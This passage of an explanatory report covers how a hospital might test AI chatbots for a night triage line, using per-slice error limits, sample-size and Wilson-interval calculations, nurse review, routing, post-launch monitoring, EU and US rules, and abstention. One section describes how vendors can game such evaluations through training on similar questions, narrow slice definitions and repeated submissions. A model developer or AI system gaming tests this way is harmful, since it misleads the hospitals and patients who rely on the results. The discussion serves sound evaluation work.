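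In two further experiments, Yin and colleagues varied the accuracy that people observed. When observed accuracy was only 55%, the effect of a stated accuracy of 90% still differed significantly from that of 50%, but no longer from that of 60%. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) later examined the effect of the model's confidence in each prediction as well. Stated and observed accuracy generally influenced whether people followed the model more than confidence did.

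People on the night line may take longer than those in these experiments to learn from experience that an average is misleading. Participants received a score for the model's first 20 predictions, but callers rarely learn whether advice was right. Even a nurse who checked every answer would see assistant A mishandle an emergency only about once in 50 questions with the original mix.

### Warnings and results by slice

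Chatbots usually come with a general warning that AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 500 people that compared this kind of warning with fuller information about the risks. Some versions of the fuller information were specific to health, and some explained how language models produce errors. The fuller information lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, which means that about two-thirds of the people who saw only the general warning trusted chatbots more than the typical person who read the fuller information did. Health-specific information lowered trust further.

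It did not make people more confident overall about when to rely on a chatbot. Those who knew more about AI became more confident, but people who dislike analytical thinking became less confident. Confidence is also a poor measure of whether people make good decisions. Among people who saw only the general warning, those who understood language models least were the most confident that they knew when to rely on them. The experiment did not test whether anyone's decisions improved.

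*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) provides the most direct test of whether results by slice help. Its 225 participants detected fake reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. One group worked alone, and a second had help from an AI that they knew to be 90% accurate overall. A third had the same help and overall figure, plus the AI's accuracy on two kinds of case where it did much worse. These extra figures appeared next to the relevant cases, which were 10 of the 30.

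The extra information could make people more accurate because they corrected more of the AI's errors on the weak slices and relied on it more for the other cases, where it was usually right. A general warning gives people no reason to trust the AI more on anything. The extra information did not significantly change people's ratings of their trust in the AI, so a survey about trust would not have shown the benefit.

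The evidence is still thin. Each combination of task and type of help had only 25 participants, and the AI systems classified items instead of holding conversations. Weak cases made up a third of the total, whereas emergencies make up 5% of the questions in A's test. No published experiment seems to have given chatbot users a breakdown like this and measured their decisions.

The benefit also depended on whether people could find the right answer once they knew that the AI might be wrong. Expertise doesn't guarantee this. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians assessed skin problems with a language model that was sometimes wrong. Their accuracy improved overall, but they also relied on the model when they shouldn't have. A nurse who knows that assistant A gets only 60% of emergencies right can take those calls herself, but a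 caller with an odd feeling in her arm can't use that figure unless she already knows her case is an emergency.

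## Building a trust profile for a high-stakes use

A caller can't look up which slice her problem belongs to, so the hospital has to decide in advance which calls an assistant may handle. It can base the decision on a trust profile, built in eight steps:

1. State the use, the users and the deployment mix.
2. Choose slices from known hazards and past incidents.
3. Set a tolerable error rate for each slice, according to severity.
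4. Work out how many cases each slice needs.
5. Test with several wordings, repeated runs and real users.
6. Report each slice with its margin of error.
7. Decide for each slice whether the assistant may answer alone, may draft answers for a nurse, or must pass the call on.
8. Monitor the results, and retest when the model, the prompt or the callers change.

The figures for the night line below are invented, but the calculations work the same way with real ones.

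### The use and the slices

The assistant will answer written messages at night, say how soon the caller needs care, and advise on medicines. It will not diagnose or prescribe. Callers include worried parents, people who speak English as a second language, and people who are alone and in pain. The line gets about 50 calls a night, of which 40% are routine, 40% are about dosing and 20% are emergencies.

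*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators to define the quality they want to measure before choosing a test, and to measure the parts of that quality separately. A test's labels are a poor guide to those parts because its makers may never have considered the hospital's hazards. The hospital should list the ways bad advice could hurt someone, then compare the list with its complaints and incident reports, and with published failures such as ChatGPT Health's answers about asthma.

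Suppose the incident reports include several near misses with children's medicines, so the hospital gives children's dosing its own row. As in the earlier example, B got only half of the test's 50 questions about children right, but 95% of the other dosing questions. A got 86% of each group right. In the call log, half of the dosing calls at night are about children, compared with a fifth of the dosing questions in the test. Correcting for this difference lowers B's expected accuracy on the night line from 89.6% to 84.2%, while A's stays at 85.2%, so A is ahead again.

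Asthma attacks should have their own row too, but the 50 emergency cases include too few of them for a useful estimate. They stay in the emergency row until someone writes more asthma cases.

### Limits set before the test

Before anyone sees a result, the hospital should decide how many errors it can tolerate. Otherwise, people may pick a limit that their preferred product happens to meet. The EU's AI Act will similarly require providers of high-risk systems to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" (European Commission, *Article 9*). In aviation, systems must already meet reliability targets that depend on the consequences of a failure, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out.

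One way to set limits is to allow the same expected harm per question in every slice. With the error weights used earlier (1 for routine questions, 5 for dosing and 100 for emergencies), a 10% error limit for routine questions corresponds to 2% for dosing and 0.1% for emergencies.

Another way to set the limit is to start from the staff's error rate. Suppose an audit finds that the hospital's nurses under-triage 0.5% of emergencies. A limit of 0.1% would be five times as strict as the nurses' rate. The hospital settles on 1% for the line as a whole, because callers now wait 40 minutes for a nurse and some hang up. With ten emergencies a night, 1% means about 37 people a year get advice that isn't urgent enough. Whoever approves the limit should see that number as well as the percentage.

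The hospital also needs a limit on false alarms, which here count as errors in the routine row.

### How many cases each slice needs

The last two columns of this table show how many cases a tester needs to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below the limit. The first of these columns gives the exact figures that the rule of three approximates.

| Slice | Share of calls | Highest tolerable error rate | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with two errors |
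|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 40% | 10% | 29 | 61 |
| Adult dosing | 20% | 2% | 149 | 313 |
| Children's dosing | 20% | 2% | 149 | 313 |
| Emergencies | 20% | 1% | 299 | 628 |

A test that allows no errors needs fewer emergencies, but it fails many good assistants. An assistant that gets only 0.25% of emergencies wrong, a quarter of the limit, has a 47% chance of handling 299 without an error. If the hospital uses 628 emergencies and allows two errors, that assistant's chance of passing rises to 79%. This calculation is called a power analysis, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends it for judging whether a benchmark has enough questions.

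An assistant whose error rate is closer to the limit needs more test cases. B gets 7% of routine questions wrong, so showing that its error rate is below 10% would take about 400 such questions. Even so, the original test distributed its 1,000 questions badly, with 700 in the slice where errors matter least and 50 in the slice where they matter most.

### Wordings, runs and callers

If a tester puts each of 628 emergencies in two wordings and runs each wording three times, the assistant produces 3,768 answers. These still cover only 628 emergencies, so the tester has to base the margin of error on the number of emergencies, not the number of answers. An emergency that the assistant mishandles in one answer out of six can count as a sixth of an error. The total divided by 628 then estimates the chance that a caller gets a bad answer, however many wordings or runs the tester uses. The tester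 should still list every emergency with at least one bad answer, because the list may show a pattern.

Evaluators should test the assistant with the prompt, settings and documents it will have in use. Those who want to know the most a model can do often adjust the prompt until it does better, but callers won't do that. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends checking automatic marking against human judgement on a representative sample. For emergencies, where the limit is 1%, a sample is not enough because a few wrong marks could decide the result. Clinicians should read every answer marked as an error and a large share of those marked as right.

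Finally, the hospital needs a trial in which people describe a problem in their own words and then say what they would do. Suppose an assistant gives the right advice in 99% of emergencies, but one caller in ten misreads it or decides to wait. The line then fails about 11% of the time, and making the model more accurate could not bring that below 10%. Some callers also ignore nurses, so the trial should include a group that talks to a nurse. The difference between the groups shows how much better or worse callers do with the assistant than with a nurse.

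### The completed profile

To report a slice, the tester needs a margin of error that works for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval is a standard choice. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ cases has some result, the interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. A was right on 30 of 50 emergencies, which gives an accuracy between 46% and 72%. B's 45 out of 50 gives 79% to 96%. The simpler method of adding and subtracting a margin breaks down for a perfect record. After 50 right answers out of 50 it gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 93% to 100%.

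The profile below uses the original test and shows error rates, so that readers can compare them with the limits.

| Slice | Limit | A: errors (95% interval) | A may | B: errors (95% interval) | B may |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 10% | 3.0% (2.0–4.5%) | answer alone | 7.0% (5.3–9.1%) | answer alone |
| Adult dosing | 2% | 14.0% (9.9–19.5%) | pass on only | 5.0% (2.7–9.0%) | draft for a nurse |
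| Children's dosing | 2% | 14.0% (7.0–26.2%) | pass on only | 50.0% (36.6–63.4%) | pass on only |
| Emergencies | 1% | 40.0% (27.6–53.8%) | pass on only | 10.0% (4.3–21.4%) | pass on only |

An assistant may answer alone only if the whole interval is below the limit. Both assistants pass on routine questions, but only provisionally, because the original test used one wording of each question and ran it once.

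If an assistant fails that requirement, the hospital could still have a nurse check its drafts. The error rate after review is the assistant's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the nurse misses. The hospital can measure that share by slipping known errors into the drafts. Suppose its nurses catch 85% of errors. B's error rate on adult dosing is at most about 9%, so review would reduce it to at most about 1.35%, which is under the limit. A's 14% would fall to 2.1%, just over the limit.

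For emergencies, nurse review would reduce B's error rate from 10% to 1.5%, so even B would exceed the limit. Nurses would have to catch 90% of its errors to meet the limit, or 95% if B's true error rate is at the top of its interval. More testing of the same version is unlikely to help, because the bottom of the interval is already four times the limit. Emergencies therefore go straight to a nurse, who does better without a draft from B.

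### Recognising an emergency

The profile assumes that someone knows which slice a call belongs to before the assistant answers it. On the night line, that job falls to a routing step, such as a short set of questions about warning signs. Any emergency that the router mistakes for a routine call gets the assistant's answer instead of a nurse's. If the router misses a share $m$ of emergencies and the assistant gets a share $e$ of those wrong, the line's error rate is

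$$m\,e+(1-m)\times 0.5\%.$$

This stays below 1% if the router misses no more than 5.3% of emergencies with B, or 1.3% with A. A answers routine questions better, but B is the safer choice for them because it does less damage when the router misses an emergency. To show that the router misses fewer than 5%, the hospital could test it on 59 emergencies and find no misses. Showing that it misses fewer than 1.3% would take about 230 emergencies, again with no misses.

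Both figures are probably too optimistic. The emergencies a router misses tend to be ones that don't sound like emergencies, and an assistant may also do worse on those. The hospital should collect the missed cases and test the assistant on them separately.

With B, nurses would handle 20 of the 50 nightly calls from the start and check B's drafts for another 10. B would answer the remaining 20 alone. That is a much smaller role than you might expect from a score of 91.1%, but it could still shorten the 40-minute wait.

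### After the launch

B would answer about 600 routine calls a month. Suppose staff read a random 100 of them and investigate whenever they find 13 or more errors. If B's error rate stays at 7%, they will have a false alarm about once every 44 months. If it rises to 15%, they will have a 75% chance of noticing each month. They also need to phone some callers afterwards, because a person who stayed at home on bad advice may never appear in the hospital's records.

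The hospital should repeat the test when the developer changes the model, when anyone edits the prompt, or when the callers change, such as when the line opens to a new region. According to Responsible AI Tracker's documentation, an update meant to raise overall accuracy can introduce failures in particular groups of cases. Suppose an update raises B's accuracy on routine questions from 93% to 96% but lowers it on adult dosing from 95% to 90%. Overall accuracy on the night line rises by 0.2 points. But the error rate on adult dosing could now be as high as 14.9%, or 2.2% after review, so B is no longer allowed to draft those answers.

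Many hospitals will use a model that runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can change it without notice. Princeton University's team recommends retesting at regular intervals to detect declines that might otherwise go unnoticed. A contract that fixes the model's version, or at least requires notice of a change, would make this easier.

### What developers and testers publish

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed that every trained model should come with a short document stating its intended uses and its results for different groups and conditions, including combinations of groups. Developers of large models now publish longer system cards. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 breaks down some results, such as those on forbidden content by type and on academic questions by language. The hospital can use a card like this to help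 choose which slices to test, but not to fill in its own table, because the developer doesn't know the hospital's callers, mix or limits.

US guidance on testing is voluntary and still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers how to choose, run and report benchmark tests, and is meant partly for organisations that deploy AI. It suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each question alongside the overall score, which would let a hospital group the results into its own categories.

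Princeton researchers, drawing on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, argue in their comment on NIST's draft that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. The draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a balance between cost and uncertainty. The researchers also want evaluators to reword tasks, make tools fail, record the model's confidence, and report how severe its failures are. They want developers to say whether a claim concerns automation or use with human review, since 90% accuracy may be enough with human review but not for automation.

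That last distinction is useful but not sufficient, as B's emergencies show. B is right 90% of the time and a nurse reviews its answers, yet it still misses the limit. Whether 90% is enough depends on how harmful the remaining errors are and how many of them the reviewer catches.

Two later documents cover other parts of the procedure. NIST's August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals, which is closer to a trust profile than a benchmark guide is. The July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it doesn't help a hospital decide which error rates are acceptable.

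### Legal duties in the EU and the US

The EU's AI Act has the strictest reporting duties, but they don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety laws, such as medical devices. A system on the market before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but one intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

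Emergency triage is on the list of sensitive uses. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, draft guidelines on the Act classify systems that prioritise patients in an emergency department as high-risk, and a chatbot that judges the urgency of a mental health crisis could also qualify, but tools for managing appointments do not. The night line's assistant would probably count as high-risk for its advice on urgency but not for booking a visit.

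Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that supplies the system. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires it to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. *Article 13* adds that the instructions must describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups of people. A provider could perhaps meet these rules with one accuracy figure and a paragraph of warnings, because neither article requires a result for each level of severity, the number of cases or a margin of error. The Act's introductory notes urge providers to avoid "misleading statements" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 74*), but a figure like 92.4% can be correct and still mislead.

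Article 9 comes closest to requiring a profile. Under the European Commission's text, the remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard as well as overall, so a provider could not use a good average to justify A's record in emergencies. But the provider judges this risk for the system's intended purpose, so a hospital with unusual callers would still have to check that judgement.

The 2026 amendment also makes audits by group easier. It lets organisations that deploy high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary.

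The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers report performance for subgroups of patients as well as overall. FDA guidance is not binding, and whether this draft covers a particular chatbot depends on what the manufacturer says the product is for.

### The cost of many slices

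One objection is that the number of slices can quickly exceed the testing budget. Four subjects, five age groups and six languages make 120 combinations. At 299 cases each, the hospital would need almost 36,000 cases, and clinicians would have to write or check them all.

Most combinations don't need that many, because only the most dangerous errors call for a limit of 1%. A model that answered 626 well-chosen questions without error would meet all four of the night line's limits, and a test of 1,315 would allow two errors in each slice. The original test had 1,000 questions, so the hospital can get a much better profile for about the same money by moving questions from the routine slice to the others.

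The tester can pool information across the many smaller slices with methods such as structured regression. Pooling is reasonable where an error does little harm, but it can hide a slice that differs from the others. A hazard serious enough to have its own limit therefore needs its own test cases.

### One figure for buyers

Buyers also object that they can't compare twenty products by reading twenty tables. They can use a summary score to make a shortlist, as long as they also require each product to pass the limits on critical slices. Under that rule, neither A nor B could take emergencies on the night line, whatever its summary score.

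A leads B on accuracy by 85.2% to 84.2%, but with the same severity weights as before, A does 8.3 units of harm per question and B does 2.6. If the hospital wants a single summary number, harm per question is more useful than accuracy, though it depends on weights that people may dispute. The limits have a weakness too, because an error rate of 0.99% passes and one of 1.01% fails, even though no practical test could tell the two apart. Publishing the interval next to the result shows a buyer how close the decision was.

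### Gaming the profile

A vendor that knows the slices can train its model on similar questions, define "emergency" narrowly, or choose the groupings after seeing the results. Fixing the slices and limits in advance prevents the vendor from choosing groupings to suit the results. Withholding the questions is a partial remedy for training on similar ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk that a model has trained on them. NIST has begun a voluntary programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, that tests models on hidden data in a closed environment. Its first three tasks are all image analysis, for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet help the night line.

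A hidden test loses its value if vendors can take it repeatedly. A model that gets 1.5% of emergencies wrong has a 1% chance of handling 299 of them without an error. If the vendor submits 20 slightly different versions, and luck alone decides each result, the chance that at least one passes is 20%. The tester can limit the number of attempts or write new questions for each one. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the answer key, and several of the disputes over medical tests were about whether the key was right.

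### Weaknesses that nobody listed

The most serious objection is that a model can pass every known slice and still fail on unknown ones. A random sample of real calls helps because it includes unforeseen problems in proportion to how often they occur. If clinicians read 1,000 random calls and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the overall rate of serious errors is below 0.3%.

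A clean random sample can still miss a small group of callers whom the assistant often fails. Suppose 0.5% of callers have a problem that nobody thought of, and the assistant fails half of them. The overall failure rate is only 0.25%, which is consistent with a clean sample, but on a line with 50 calls a night it amounts to about 46 serious failures a year. A random sample puts a limit on the total harm from an unknown weakness, but it gives little information about how badly the affected callers fare.

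### Abstention and human review

Another defence is to let the assistant abstain by handing a call to a nurse when its confidence is low. In principle this covers unknown slices, since nobody has to list them in advance. It works only if the assistant has good discrimination, meaning that its confidence is lower when it is wrong.

Suppose the assistant gets a share $e$ of cases wrong before it can abstain. Once it may abstain, it still answers a share $r$ of the cases that it would get right and a share $s$ of those that it would get wrong. Its error rate on the cases it answers is

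$$\frac{e\,s}{e\,s+(1-e)\,r}.$$

B gets 10% of emergencies wrong. To bring that down to 1%, B must be 11 times as likely to answer a case it would get right as one it would get wrong, so $r$ must be 11 times as large as $s$. The next table shows how many emergencies B could then answer at different levels of discrimination, measured by AUROC, if the confidence scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width.

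| AUROC | Emergencies B could answer with a 1% error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4% |
| 0.85 | 32% |
| 0.90 | 52% |
| 0.95 | 74% |

The predictor based on 18 difficulty scales achieved an AUROC of 0.75 on new benchmarks. At that level, nurses would still have to take 96% of the emergencies. Better calibration would not change this, and Princeton University's team recommends measuring calibration and discrimination separately. In its comment to NIST, the team concludes that most agents can't predict which tasks they will fail, so nobody should trust them to decide when to call for help.

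How well abstention works also depends on the nurses. If the assistant hands over too many calls, the queue grows and callers hang up, which is the problem the assistant was meant to solve. A nurse who receives a call with the assistant's draft attached may follow the draft, so passing on only the caller's own words is safer in emergencies.

An AUROC for the whole test can also mislead. Suppose A gave 97% confidence to every routine question, 86% to every dosing question and 60% to every emergency. Its AUROC over the 1,000 questions would be 0.75, because it makes more errors in the slices where its confidence is lower. But every emergency answer would have the same confidence, so the AUROC within that slice would be 0.5, and abstaining at low confidence could not separate the 20 wrong answers from the 30 right ones. The hospital therefore has to measure discrimination within each critical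 slice. B's 50 emergencies would provide only five errors for this measurement, which is another reason to write several hundred new test emergencies before letting B answer real ones.
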